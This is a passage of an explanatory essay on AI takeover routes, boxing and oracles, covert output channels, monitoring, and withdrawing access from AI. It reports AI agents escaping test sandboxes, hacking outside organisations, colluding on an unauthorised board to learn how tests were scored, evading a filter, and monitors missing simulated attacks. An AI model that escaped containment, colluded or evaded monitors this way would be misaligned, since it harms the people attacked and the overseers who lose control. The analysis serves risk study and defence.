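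The argument is strongest where defenders get good tools first and have time to use them, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. It is weaker for defenders who can't afford the tools, such as a small water company that still runs twenty-year-old software. It doesn't apply to a coup by leaders with sole access to the best AI, unless others get similar systems.

### Would rival AIs keep each other in check?

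Several companies and countries are developing advanced AI, and their systems won't all have the same aims. An AI that tried to seize power might face other AIs that rival developers had built to stop it. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable objection to many horror stories about new weapons. But he thinks it fails if AIs in general have aims that conflict with ours and are willing to cooperate with each other. The outcome would then depend on how many AIs there were and what they controlled, compared with people.

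The AIs would have to agree on more than their dislike of human control, however. They would need to divide what they won, and each would have to trust the others to keep the bargain. A weaker AI might do better by reporting the plot, especially if people could offer it a reward that it believed they would pay. Suppose a plot needs 20 AIs and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is

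0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If the 20 are copies of one model that always make the same choice, the chance is 90%. The 10% is invented, but the comparison suggests that people are safer if their AIs come from developers who trained them in different ways than if everyone uses the same model.

Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. Developers train them on much of the same text, and some use one model's output to train another. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. This shows that agents from one company can work together against an outsider, but not that they would cooperate with a competitor's agents.

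Competition between AIs can also harm people. Two AI-run armies might prevent each other from taking over and still fight a war that kills many people. In the gradual scenario, competition causes the problem, since each company automates because its rivals do. Rival AIs therefore restrain plots but do little against pressures that affect all of them in the same way.

### Law and trade

Most people who could rob a neighbour don't, even if they dislike him, because they fear the police and many have more to gain from dealing with other people than from stealing. Hanson argued in 2009 that such legal and economic incentives matter more for our safety than whether AIs share our values. AIs would need property rights and contracts to deal with one another, and if they confiscated what humans owned, each AI would have to wonder whether it was next. If that worry held them back, humans could live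 somewhat like retired people, whose property the law protects even though they no longer work.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Without such rights, they argue, an AI has little to lose by attacking. People can switch it off whenever they like, and may well do so if they fear it, so each side has a reason to strike first.

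The table shows what an AI might gain in each case. The numbers are invented, and g is the AI's gain from future trade with people.

| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 3 + g | 0 |
| AI attacks | 5 | 1 |

Without trade, g is zero and the AI does better by attacking. It gets 5 rather than 3 if people are peaceful, and 1 rather than 0 if they attack. If g is above 2, the AI does better by staying peaceful when people do. It still does better by attacking if it expects an attack, so peace needs trust as well as profit. Trust could build up through small deals, since neither side loses much if the other breaks one.

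People might have something to trade even if AI were better at everything. Suppose a robot can repair ten pumps or write 1,000 pages of technical manuals in an hour, while a person can repair two pumps or write one page. They agree to trade ten pages for each pump repaired. The person repairs two pumps in an hour and gets 20 pages, which would have taken her 20 hours to write. The robot writes those pages in 72 seconds and avoids 12 minutes of repairs. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is why a surgeon who types quickly may still hire a typist.

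But this shows only that the AI gains more by trading with people than by ignoring them. It might gain even more by taking their property. If the land and electricity that support one worker could run another robot, the AI would get ten pumps an hour by taking those resources and two by trading with the worker. Horses were still useful for some jobs after tractors arrived, but most were no longer worth feeding, so the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

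Hanson's argument applies even to people who have no work to sell, such as retired people, but it depends on AIs being unable or unwilling to write a law that protects their own property and not ours. Human societies have often had such laws. European settlers in North America enforced contracts among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

Giving AIs legal rights would also make some routes to losing control easier. An AI with a bank account and the right to sign a lease wouldn't need a human ally to get property for a base. Several US states are moving away from AI rights, with laws that deny AI legal personhood. Karnofsky would welcome a compromise that respected AI rights if AIs turned out to deserve them, but he wouldn't count on getting one from AIs that could defeat us completely. The best time for a compromise would be while AIs still needed something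 from people and people could still enforce its terms.

### The routes compared

One route can lead to another. A dictator's AI army that seemed obedient might turn out to be misaligned, and AIs looking for a base might find a government that had already handed its decisions to AI. The gradual route leaves more time to respond than the others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a build-up of smaller disruptions with no single AI behind them, so managing it would largely mean controlling how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their needs.

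| Route | Access needed | Likely warning signs | Restraints that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive invention | Scientific records, some money, suppliers, and a few helpers who don't know the purpose | Perhaps none before the attack; unusual orders for laboratory supplies; a sudden jump in what one AI can do | Suppliers that check orders and customers; the time that experiments take |
| Protected base | Very many copies, servers, land, and human allies or a friendly government | AIs that falsify records or break into computers; firms with huge computing bills and hardly any staff | Monitoring of large data centres; cutting off power, money and parts; rival AIs that report plots |
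| Coup with obedient AI | Control of military and government systems; sole use of the best models by a few people | Leaders who replace staff with AI that answers only to them, or who block outside inspections | Tests for secret loyalties; AIs that refuse illegal orders; similar tools for other institutions |
| Gradual handover | Everyday decisions throughout business and government | A falling share of income for workers; states that live on taxes from AI; services that nobody can run without it | Votes, strikes and protest while they still have force; taxes on AI profits; staff who can still do the work |

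## Can a powerful AI be isolated and still be useful?

We could lose control of a powerful AI only if it had some access, so an obvious precaution is to keep it in a sealed computer and let out only its answers. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed something like this in the 1980s. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people, but thought we could surround them with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use them safely.

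### A prisoner who thinks fast

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. After a few years of your own time, he writes, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set you free. Three years is about 94.7 million seconds, so for the masters this would take

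94,700,000 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 95 seconds

If they then spent ten minutes reading the advice, you would have another 19 years to prepare your next message.

Extra time is less useful to Vinge's prisoner if he knows little about his masters, but an AI trained on human writing would know a great deal about them. The prisoner also gets out only if the masters act on his advice, for instance by building a machine whose design they don't fully understand. They can ignore the advice, but if they never intended to act on any, they had little reason to ask for it.

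Vinge also doubted Drexler's other safeguard, rules built into the AI's mind. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the AI clearly less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions.

### The AI-box games

Some people told Yudkowsky that no AI could talk them into releasing it, because they could always say no. In 2002 he offered to test this by playing the AI himself. The other player, the gatekeeper, would win a small payment by keeping the AI in its box. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours.

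After two games, Yudkowsky published suggested rules for future ones:

- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but may refuse for any reason, however illogical.
- The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly. Tricking someone into typing "You are out" doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept a dangerous blueprint.
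- The AI player decides the results of any test within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one, and the gatekeeper can't claim that it killed the patients.
- Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July, with $20. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky played three more games after people offered him thousands of dollars to convince them. He won one and lost two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he was losing. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, another player, Tuxedage, reported further wins and then rewrote some of the rules.

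Yudkowsky's record of three wins in five games is weak evidence of how often such persuasion works. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. They were far from a random sample, because all were interested enough in AI to volunteer. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The secrecy makes them weaker still. Yudkowsky keeps the transcripts secret because, he says, anyone who read one would insist that they would have resisted. But without transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether he won with an argument that would work for a real AI. For example, a gatekeeper might have decided that making the public take AI risk more seriously was worth losing $10. A real gatekeeper would have far more to lose by releasing the AI, but might also have more to gain if the AI could plausibly cure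 a dying relative.

The games are evidence that a few hours of text can change the mind of someone who had resolved to refuse. They are much weaker evidence against boxing in general. One person who released the AI in such a game wrote afterwards that they still supported boxing where it made sense. A laboratory could also require several people to agree before releasing the AI, which Yudkowsky's rules exclude. However, even a small risk adds up if people keep talking to the AI. If each conversation had a 1% chance of ending in release, the chance of at least one release in 100 conversations would be 63%.

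### A "leakproof" world

The philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter box, a simulated training world like the one described earlier, which people would watch from outside. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of one of his talks, he thought simulated evolution was the most plausible way to get far beyond human intelligence, and that the safest way to do it was in a virtual world. That world would have no "red pills", which in the film *The Matrix* let people leave the simulation.

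In a paper the following year, Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof version was impossible, or at least pointless. People have to observe the simulated world to get anything from it, and whatever they see can influence them. If the AI knew enough about its observers, it could behave in ways that made them want to release it. So besides containing the AI, developers would have to keep information about people out of the simulated world.

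Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape would almost certainly succeed. He was more hopeful about the early stages, when AI was around human level or somewhat above. People could study such systems first, then allow limited communication, and only later give the ones that seemed benign a body or access to their own code. If a system seemed dangerous, they could slow down its simulation while they worked on other systems. He was reluctant to switch the simulation off, because he considered deleting a population of conscious AIs a form of genocide.

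Isolation of this kind gives people time to study an AI, but only if nobody else releases a similar system first. In *The Singularity*, a later reply to commentators, Chalmers wrote that someone would probably produce an unconfined AI smarter than humans eventually. He thought it would be better if the first one were benign, so he disagreed with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who held that a confined AI should never be released, even if it seemed safe.

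### An AI that only answers questions

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a less extreme arrangement, an "oracle" AI that only answers questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

An oracle might have aims that it could advance through its answers. If it had learned to give as many correct answers as possible, for example, it would benefit from more computing power and easier questions. It might give a factory owner advice that led to more computers being built. Bostrom later suggested building several oracles with slightly different programs and showing people an answer only if all of them agreed. This would catch some errors and manipulation, but systems trained on the same text could share a mistake or even an aim.

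Researchers have also proposed a "counterfactual" oracle, which would choose each answer as if nobody would read it. Suppose a railway asks how many passengers it will have next month. On randomly chosen occasions, a machine locks the answer away unread and later compares it with the true number. Only these unread answers affect the oracle's training, so it gains nothing by influencing the railway's managers. This works for forecasts that a program can score later, but it works badly for a question like "How can we prevent the next crash?", because nobody can tell whether the advice is good unless someone follows it.

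All of these designs face a tradeoff between isolation and usefulness. An oracle's answers are useful only if people act on them, and through those actions the oracle affects the world. If a pharmaceutical company manufactures a drug designed by a sealed AI, that AI has influenced what the factory produces, even though it is physically isolated.

### Twenty answers

One way to limit an oracle's influence is to limit how much it can say. Suppose an oracle may answer only yes or no, and only to twenty questions. The number of different sequences it can give is

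2²⁰ = 1,048,576

Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick any one item from a list of about a million. A chemist with a numbered list of 1,048,576 compounds could ask whether the best antibiotic was in the first half, then in the first half of what remained, and so on. After twenty answers, one compound would be left. The answers could also lead the chemist to a poison on the list, but they couldn't describe a compound that wasn't on it.

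By contrast, English text carries very roughly ten bits of information per word (a bit is one yes-or-no choice). A 300-word answer therefore allows something like 2³⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with about 900 digits. Such an answer could contain a new design or a persuasive argument. Limiting the answer to twenty bits makes manipulation much harder, but it also removes most of the reasons for building a superintelligence.

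A limit on each conversation also doesn't limit the total information the oracle sends out. If 1,000 employees each asked it twenty yes-or-no questions a day for 250 working days, its answers would add up to five million bits, about as much as the text of a novel.

The channel may be wider than it looks, too. If the oracle can choose in which second of a minute each answer appears, it has 120 options per question instead of two:

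120²⁰ ≈ 3.8 × 10⁴¹

That is about 138 bits instead of 20. Computer scientists have studied such unintended channels since 1973, when Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" of stopping a program from leaking the data it works with. Releasing every answer at a fixed time would close this channel.

Even an AI that can send out a single yes-or-no answer and nothing else can be dangerous if a lot depends on that answer. If an engineer asks whether a bridge is safe to open, a false "yes" could kill hundreds of people. Restricting the number of bits limits how complicated an instruction can be, but the harm also depends on the question and on whether anyone checks the answer before acting.

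### Answers that are easy to check

The best questions for an isolated AI are therefore hard to answer but easy to check. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone given the answer, 89 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the search can be too much for any existing computer, while the check still takes a fraction of a second.

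Mathematical proofs can have the same property. If a mathematician writes a theorem in a formal language, a fairly simple program can check whether each step of a proof follows from the rules, so nobody has to trust the AI or read the proof. The AI could still hide a message in its choice of proof, since most theorems have many valid ones. If people only need to know whether the theorem is true, they can keep the proof inside the box and let out only the checker's verdict, which is one bit.

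| Task | How people can check the answer | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find the factors of a large number | Multiply them | Someone uses the factors to break a code |
| Prove a theorem | Run a proof checker | The formal statement doesn't match what the mathematician meant, or the checker has a bug |
| Write a railway timetable | A program looks for trains on the same track at the same time | Nobody listed a rule that matters, such as time for repairs |
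| Design a drug | Trials that take years | Harm that appears late or that nobody looked for |
| Advise a government in a crisis | Often impossible before acting | The advice serves the AI's aims |

The AI's outputs get harder to check further down the table, and many of the things people most want from AGI are near the bottom. An AI company couldn't earn much by selling only theorems. But the outputs in the top rows can still be useful. A formal proof that a piece of software has no security flaw of a certain type could protect a hospital, and the AI that found the proof would never have to connect to the hospital's network.

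### "Superintelligence cannot be contained"

If people can't check an AI's answer, perhaps they could check the AI itself and run it only if it would do no harm. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued that no general procedure can determine whether an AI would do harm. A journal published the paper in 2021, and its title has led many people to think mathematics rules out containment.

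Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If you had a checker that could, you could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. It would loop forever if the checker answered "stops" and stop if the checker answered "runs forever", so the checker would be wrong either way.

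Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful, such as opening the gates of a dam.
3. Running T is harmless in itself, because it only calculates. The new program therefore does harm if T finishes, and otherwise doesn't.
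4. A perfect harm checker, given the new program, would reveal whether T finishes. Since no program can do that for every T and I, there is no perfect harm checker.

For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding one, but nobody has proved that none exists. A checker would have to settle this problem, which has been open since 1742, to decide whether the dam is safe from this program.

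The proof is correct, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no checker can always answer correctly for every possible program, which doesn't exclude proofs about particular programs. For example, anyone who reads a program that prints "hello" and stops can see that it will not open a dam.

People can also use a checker that sometimes fails to reach a verdict. It would approve a program only if it found a proof of safety within an hour, and operators would run only approved programs. This checker would reject many harmless programs, including the one that searches for an even number, if that program really would run forever. But it would never approve a harmful program if its definition of harm was right. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment excludes this solution, because it requires controls that block a machine when there is reason to expect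 harm and allow it otherwise. A box that blocks everything prevents harm but doesn't meet this definition, so their theorem is partly a mathematical version of the tradeoff between safety and usefulness.

One of their own examples also shows how much people can prove about particular cases. A "busy beaver" is a very small program that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that nobody had proved whether about 40 programs with five internal states would run forever. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers settled the question for every program of that size, and a proof checker confirmed the result. No general method yet works for all sizes.

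Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers prove things about restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling. But they argue that a superintelligence couldn't be restricted in this way and still help with epidemics or poverty, since it would need flexible programming, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This is a better argument against containment than the theorem, because it concerns practice. Nobody today can prove much about what a model with a trillion weights will do, and nobody has defined "harm to humans" precisely enough for a program to check. A laboratory that required such a proof before running any AI would probably be unable to run one.

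It is more realistic to prove things about the box than about the AI. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. The core controls which programs can use which memory and devices, so a proof about it can hold no matter what those programs do. The proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and it can't stop a person from following the AI's bad advice. But it could rule out many of the software errors that let a program escape an ordinary box.

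### The escapes of 2026

The AIs that escaped from tests in 2026 were far weaker than those Vinge and Chalmers had in mind. In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking ability in an environment meant to be closed. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

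Three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, broke into three real organisations during security tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026. Anthropic said it had set up the tests incorrectly. Mythos 5 had also published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. OpenAI had another incident that month, when an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot despite a filter meant to prevent it, the Press Trust of India reported.

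In these cases the agents escaped through technical gaps and didn't have to persuade a gatekeeper. They didn't need to want freedom either. An agent trying to score well on a test has a reason to look outside the box if the scoring program, or information about it, is there. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how carefully companies build their boxes than of how secure a box could be. They still count against boxing, because the companies knew they were testing hacking ability and had good reason to be careful.

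A hacking test measures very little if the agent has no tools and nothing to attack, so testers have to put a dangerous system close to a network. They could use a laboratory with no physical connection to the internet and fill it with imitation companies, like the imitation banks the UK AI Security Institute used. That costs more and is less realistic, and some models behave differently once they notice the imitation. It is worse if an agent mistakes a real company for part of the exercise, because it may attack the company while trying to do what its testers asked.

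## Could access be withdrawn once it has been given?

When a box fails, or nobody has built one, people have to take access back from an AI that already has it. How hard that is depends mostly on how far the AI has spread. The table lists responses from narrowest to widest, with rough estimates of their speed.

| Response | Who can do it | How fast | Cost to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke one agent's permissions | Its user or employer, a bank, a cloud company | Seconds to minutes, once someone notices a problem | Usually small: the agent's work stops |
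| Withdraw a model | Its developer, sometimes on a government's orders | Hours | Every customer loses the model |
| Stop a developer's computers | The developer, the data centre's owner, or a government that cuts the power | Minutes to hours | Everyone who uses any service on those machines loses it |
| Cut networks | Network operators and governments in many countries | Hours to days, and perhaps never completely | Payments, hospitals and transport suffer |
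| Damage electronics over a wide area | A state with nuclear weapons and missiles | Minutes for one region, longer for many | Long power cuts and a risk of nuclear war |

### Catching one agent in time

Cancelling a login is easy, but someone first has to notice that it's necessary. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents hacked Hugging Face. An AI monitor reads the reasoning that agents write as they work and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown with no human involved.

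Withdrawing access within half an hour is probably soon enough for most agents. Even if rogue copies doubled every 53 minutes, as in Palisade's simulation, 100 of them would grow to only about 148 in that time. In a day they would double 27 times, unless they ran out of machines first.

OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company built the system knowing how that attack had unfolded, so a new kind of attack would be a better test. Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. The attacks were designed for the test, and a clumsy agent would presumably be easier to catch. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses,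 some of which the company has fixed.

The software company Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the passwords and digital keys an AI agent needs. An operator can use it to stop one request, one agent or a whole company's account. Salesforce says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But the switch can only block passwords and keys the operator knows about, so it wouldn't close an account that an agent had secretly opened elsewhere.

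### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for cyber defence. Three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

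Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government gave approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Much of the disruption fell on customers, but they had had the model for only three days and could go back to older ones. The product they got back was also slightly worse, because a new safeguard against the Amazon technique blocks more harmless programming requests. In its guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls could make a future suspension narrower.

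The suspension took one model out of use, but the ability that worried the government probably remained available in others. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could write the same demonstration of an attack. The company had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but outsiders can repeat the test on any of those models that are still available.

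### Seven months to remove Claude from the Pentagon

The US military had used Claude for much longer. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). The order followed a dispute over contract terms, not a malfunction. Anthropic had insisted on terms against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Defense Department wanted to use it for every lawful purpose. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, most agencies had to stop at once, but the Pentagon got six months because its military platforms already relied on the technology.

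Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, describes what stood in the way:

- Palantir, a software company, had used Claude's coding tool to build parts of Maven, the military's system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Those parts would need rebuilding.
- A replacement needs approval for classified networks. One contractor's chief executive said this could take 12 to 18 months.
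- Some staff went back to searching large sets of data by hand in Excel.
- Others delayed on purpose, because they were still using Claude to automate tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope that the two sides would settle.

The Pentagon also let units apply to keep using Claude past the deadline in critical operations with "no viable alternative", according to a memo quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*. The memo gave priority to removing Anthropic's products from systems connected with nuclear weapons and missile defence.

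Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of the move was complete by 10 September. He told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that Maven had switched months earlier. The remaining tenth may have included important work. People familiar with the matter said in a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, that the military was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. The Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped, more than seven months after the order and over a month after its own deadline.

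Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir earns money from Maven, so it has little reason to admit to disruption. Even if he is right, the military had seven months to prepare, and it might not have that long in an emergency.

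Withdrawing access also makes work for contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to look for direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology and to be careful about what they certify. The law was uncertain for months. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a California judge sided with Anthropic in August over the government's wider restrictions, while an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion in September by two votes to one. More of the public took up Claude during this time, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, so losing one large customer didn't shrink the model's overall reach.

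Officials could have cut Claude off much faster if they had been willing to lose the work it did. Replacing it took most of the seven months. Replacing a system gets harder as people depend on it more, because they build more software around it and get less practice working without it. The longer they use it, the more they would lose by stopping, and they become more likely to ask for an exception. Nobody has reported that Claude resisted its removal, but a misaligned AI could make removal harder, for example by writing software that only it can maintain.

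The Pentagon also replaced one AI with others, including ChatGPT and Grok. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and having several protects against the failure of one supplier. But the military may depend on AI as much as before, and if a crisis made all the leading models suspect, it would have to go back to using Excel.

### When developers stop their own computers

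In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

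OpenAI went further in September, after more incidents, and promised to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. (Inference means running a trained model.) The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would not resume training until it was confident that it had added enough safeguards, and that it set no date for this. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

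These pauses are good evidence that developers can stop their machines and will sometimes do so to their own disadvantage. The disadvantage was mainly delay, and customers waited longer for models they had never used. Switching off a product that millions of people already pay for would be a much harder decision. A company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and has a strong reason to do so if its rivals keep training.

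An outside authority could also control whether an AGI's chips keep working. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid licence. The chips would stop working if the licence ran out or an authority refused to renew it. Versions of this technology exist, but engineers would have to make them much harder to circumvent. The countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to require the technology in all of the most advanced ones.

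Such a switch would also give great power to whoever issued the licences. The order against Anthropic punished it for insisting on limits to what its AI could do. A government planning the kind of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe could use licences to switch off everyone's AI except its own.

### Published weights

None of this works on a model whose weights are public. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o despite its admirers' protests because the model ran only where the company allowed it. Once other people have downloaded a model's weights, deleting the original or changing the licence doesn't affect their copies.

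Suppose that 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9% of them delete it when asked. Ten copies would remain:

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

Any of the ten owners could put the files back online for everyone else. The effect is the same if a thief publishes weights the developer meant to keep private.

People can still make a published model less useful to an attacker. Cloud companies can refuse to run it, which matters if the model is too large for an ordinary computer, and software companies can repair the flaws it can exploit. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for this kind of defence because it stops harm at the moment an AI attempts it. A well-defended power station is safer whoever runs the AI, even if the model is open and can no longer be confined to the developer's laboratory. But defenders have to protect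 every power station, because an attacker needs only one that they missed.

### RAND's three last resorts

If copies of a hostile AI were running all over the world, shutting down one company's computers wouldn't be enough. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three global responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer, who also worked on RAND's extinction study, assumes that the AI threatens an imminent catastrophe and can survive without human maintenance.

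The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can burn out electronics below. A single one would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering even a tenth of it would take

150,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

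The nuclear explosions would have to be spaced out, because the upper atmosphere needs time to recover before the next pulse. Even then, the data centres might survive. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the strength of the pulse inside to about a tenth, and nobody can find out how much damage would result without setting off the explosions. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people need to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers might retaliate, since the explosions would look just like a first strike. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

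The second option is to shut down the internet, so that copies of the AI can't spread or coordinate. The most practical target is the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine are headquartered in the United States. But many other computers store copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A clever AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

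Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough and much harder. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables, counting planned ones. Shutting down the largest 10 to 20 exchange points and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private lines and satellites would still carry some. The shutdown would also disrupt many hospitals, banks and traffic systems. It wouldn't delete any copies of the AGI, so people would have to find and delete them without the internet.

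The third option is to release a specialised AI against the hostile one. It could copy itself onto as many computers as possible, leaving less capacity for the hostile AI, or search for copies of the hostile AI and delete them. Vermeer considers this more promising than the other two options, though highly speculative. The defenders could give their AI whole data centres, while its opponent might have to steal computing power one machine at a time. But the restrictions needed to keep the defenders' AI under control may cause it to lose, and without them it may become a second uncontrolled AI.

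Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention and planning more important. The study is weaker evidence about a problem that people catch early, because an AI that has just escaped may be in only one or two places and the study leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. Vermeer excludes these measures because they lack the global reach he requires, but he expects them to be an important part of any response.

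### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

A government with good options still has to choose between them, and it may not know whom it is fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, beginning in spring 2025. Across the four runs, 50 people played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and most of the rest were analysts.

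In the first half, unknown attackers have hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power control systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, for no known reason.

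The players' choices in the first half depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so misidentifying the attacker could undermine the response it needed.

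The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of important infrastructure. But they didn't know which systems to unplug first, or whether the government could shut down robots and vehicles that belonged to thousands of companies. Some wanted to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines, but others objected that people might smash equipment the country would need for its recovery. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet connections they would use to organise the response.

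The scenario's designers decided that the agents would spread so far, so the exercise is no evidence that real ones could. It is better evidence of how officials might reason in such a crisis, and its first half has since had a small real-world parallel. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI had access to its own records, but found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. A government investigating from outside might need longer, especially if the AI had tried to make the attack look like someone else's work.

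### What favours the defenders

A few known firms own most of the chips that can run the best models, so a government could order those firms to switch the chips off. Anthropic was able to suspend Fable 5 for every customer at once, including those who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. This control is greatest before an AI has copied itself elsewhere, and it shrinks as smaller models become more capable.

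*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that countries should build the means to halt dangerous AI work before they need them, and prepare for international agreements on using them. It considers every other course it examines unacceptably risky. People who think that goes too far could still want the means to halt AI work, since having them doesn't commit a country to using them. Without an agreement, one country might try to stop another's AI by sabotage, which the other could mistake for the start of a war.

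Fallbacks reduce the harm done by cutting off an AGI. The players in RAND's exercise asked for manual controls, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and secure ways to communicate. Jackson similarly argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. Spare systems and trained staff cost money even when nothing goes wrong, so a company under pressure from competitors may cut them first.

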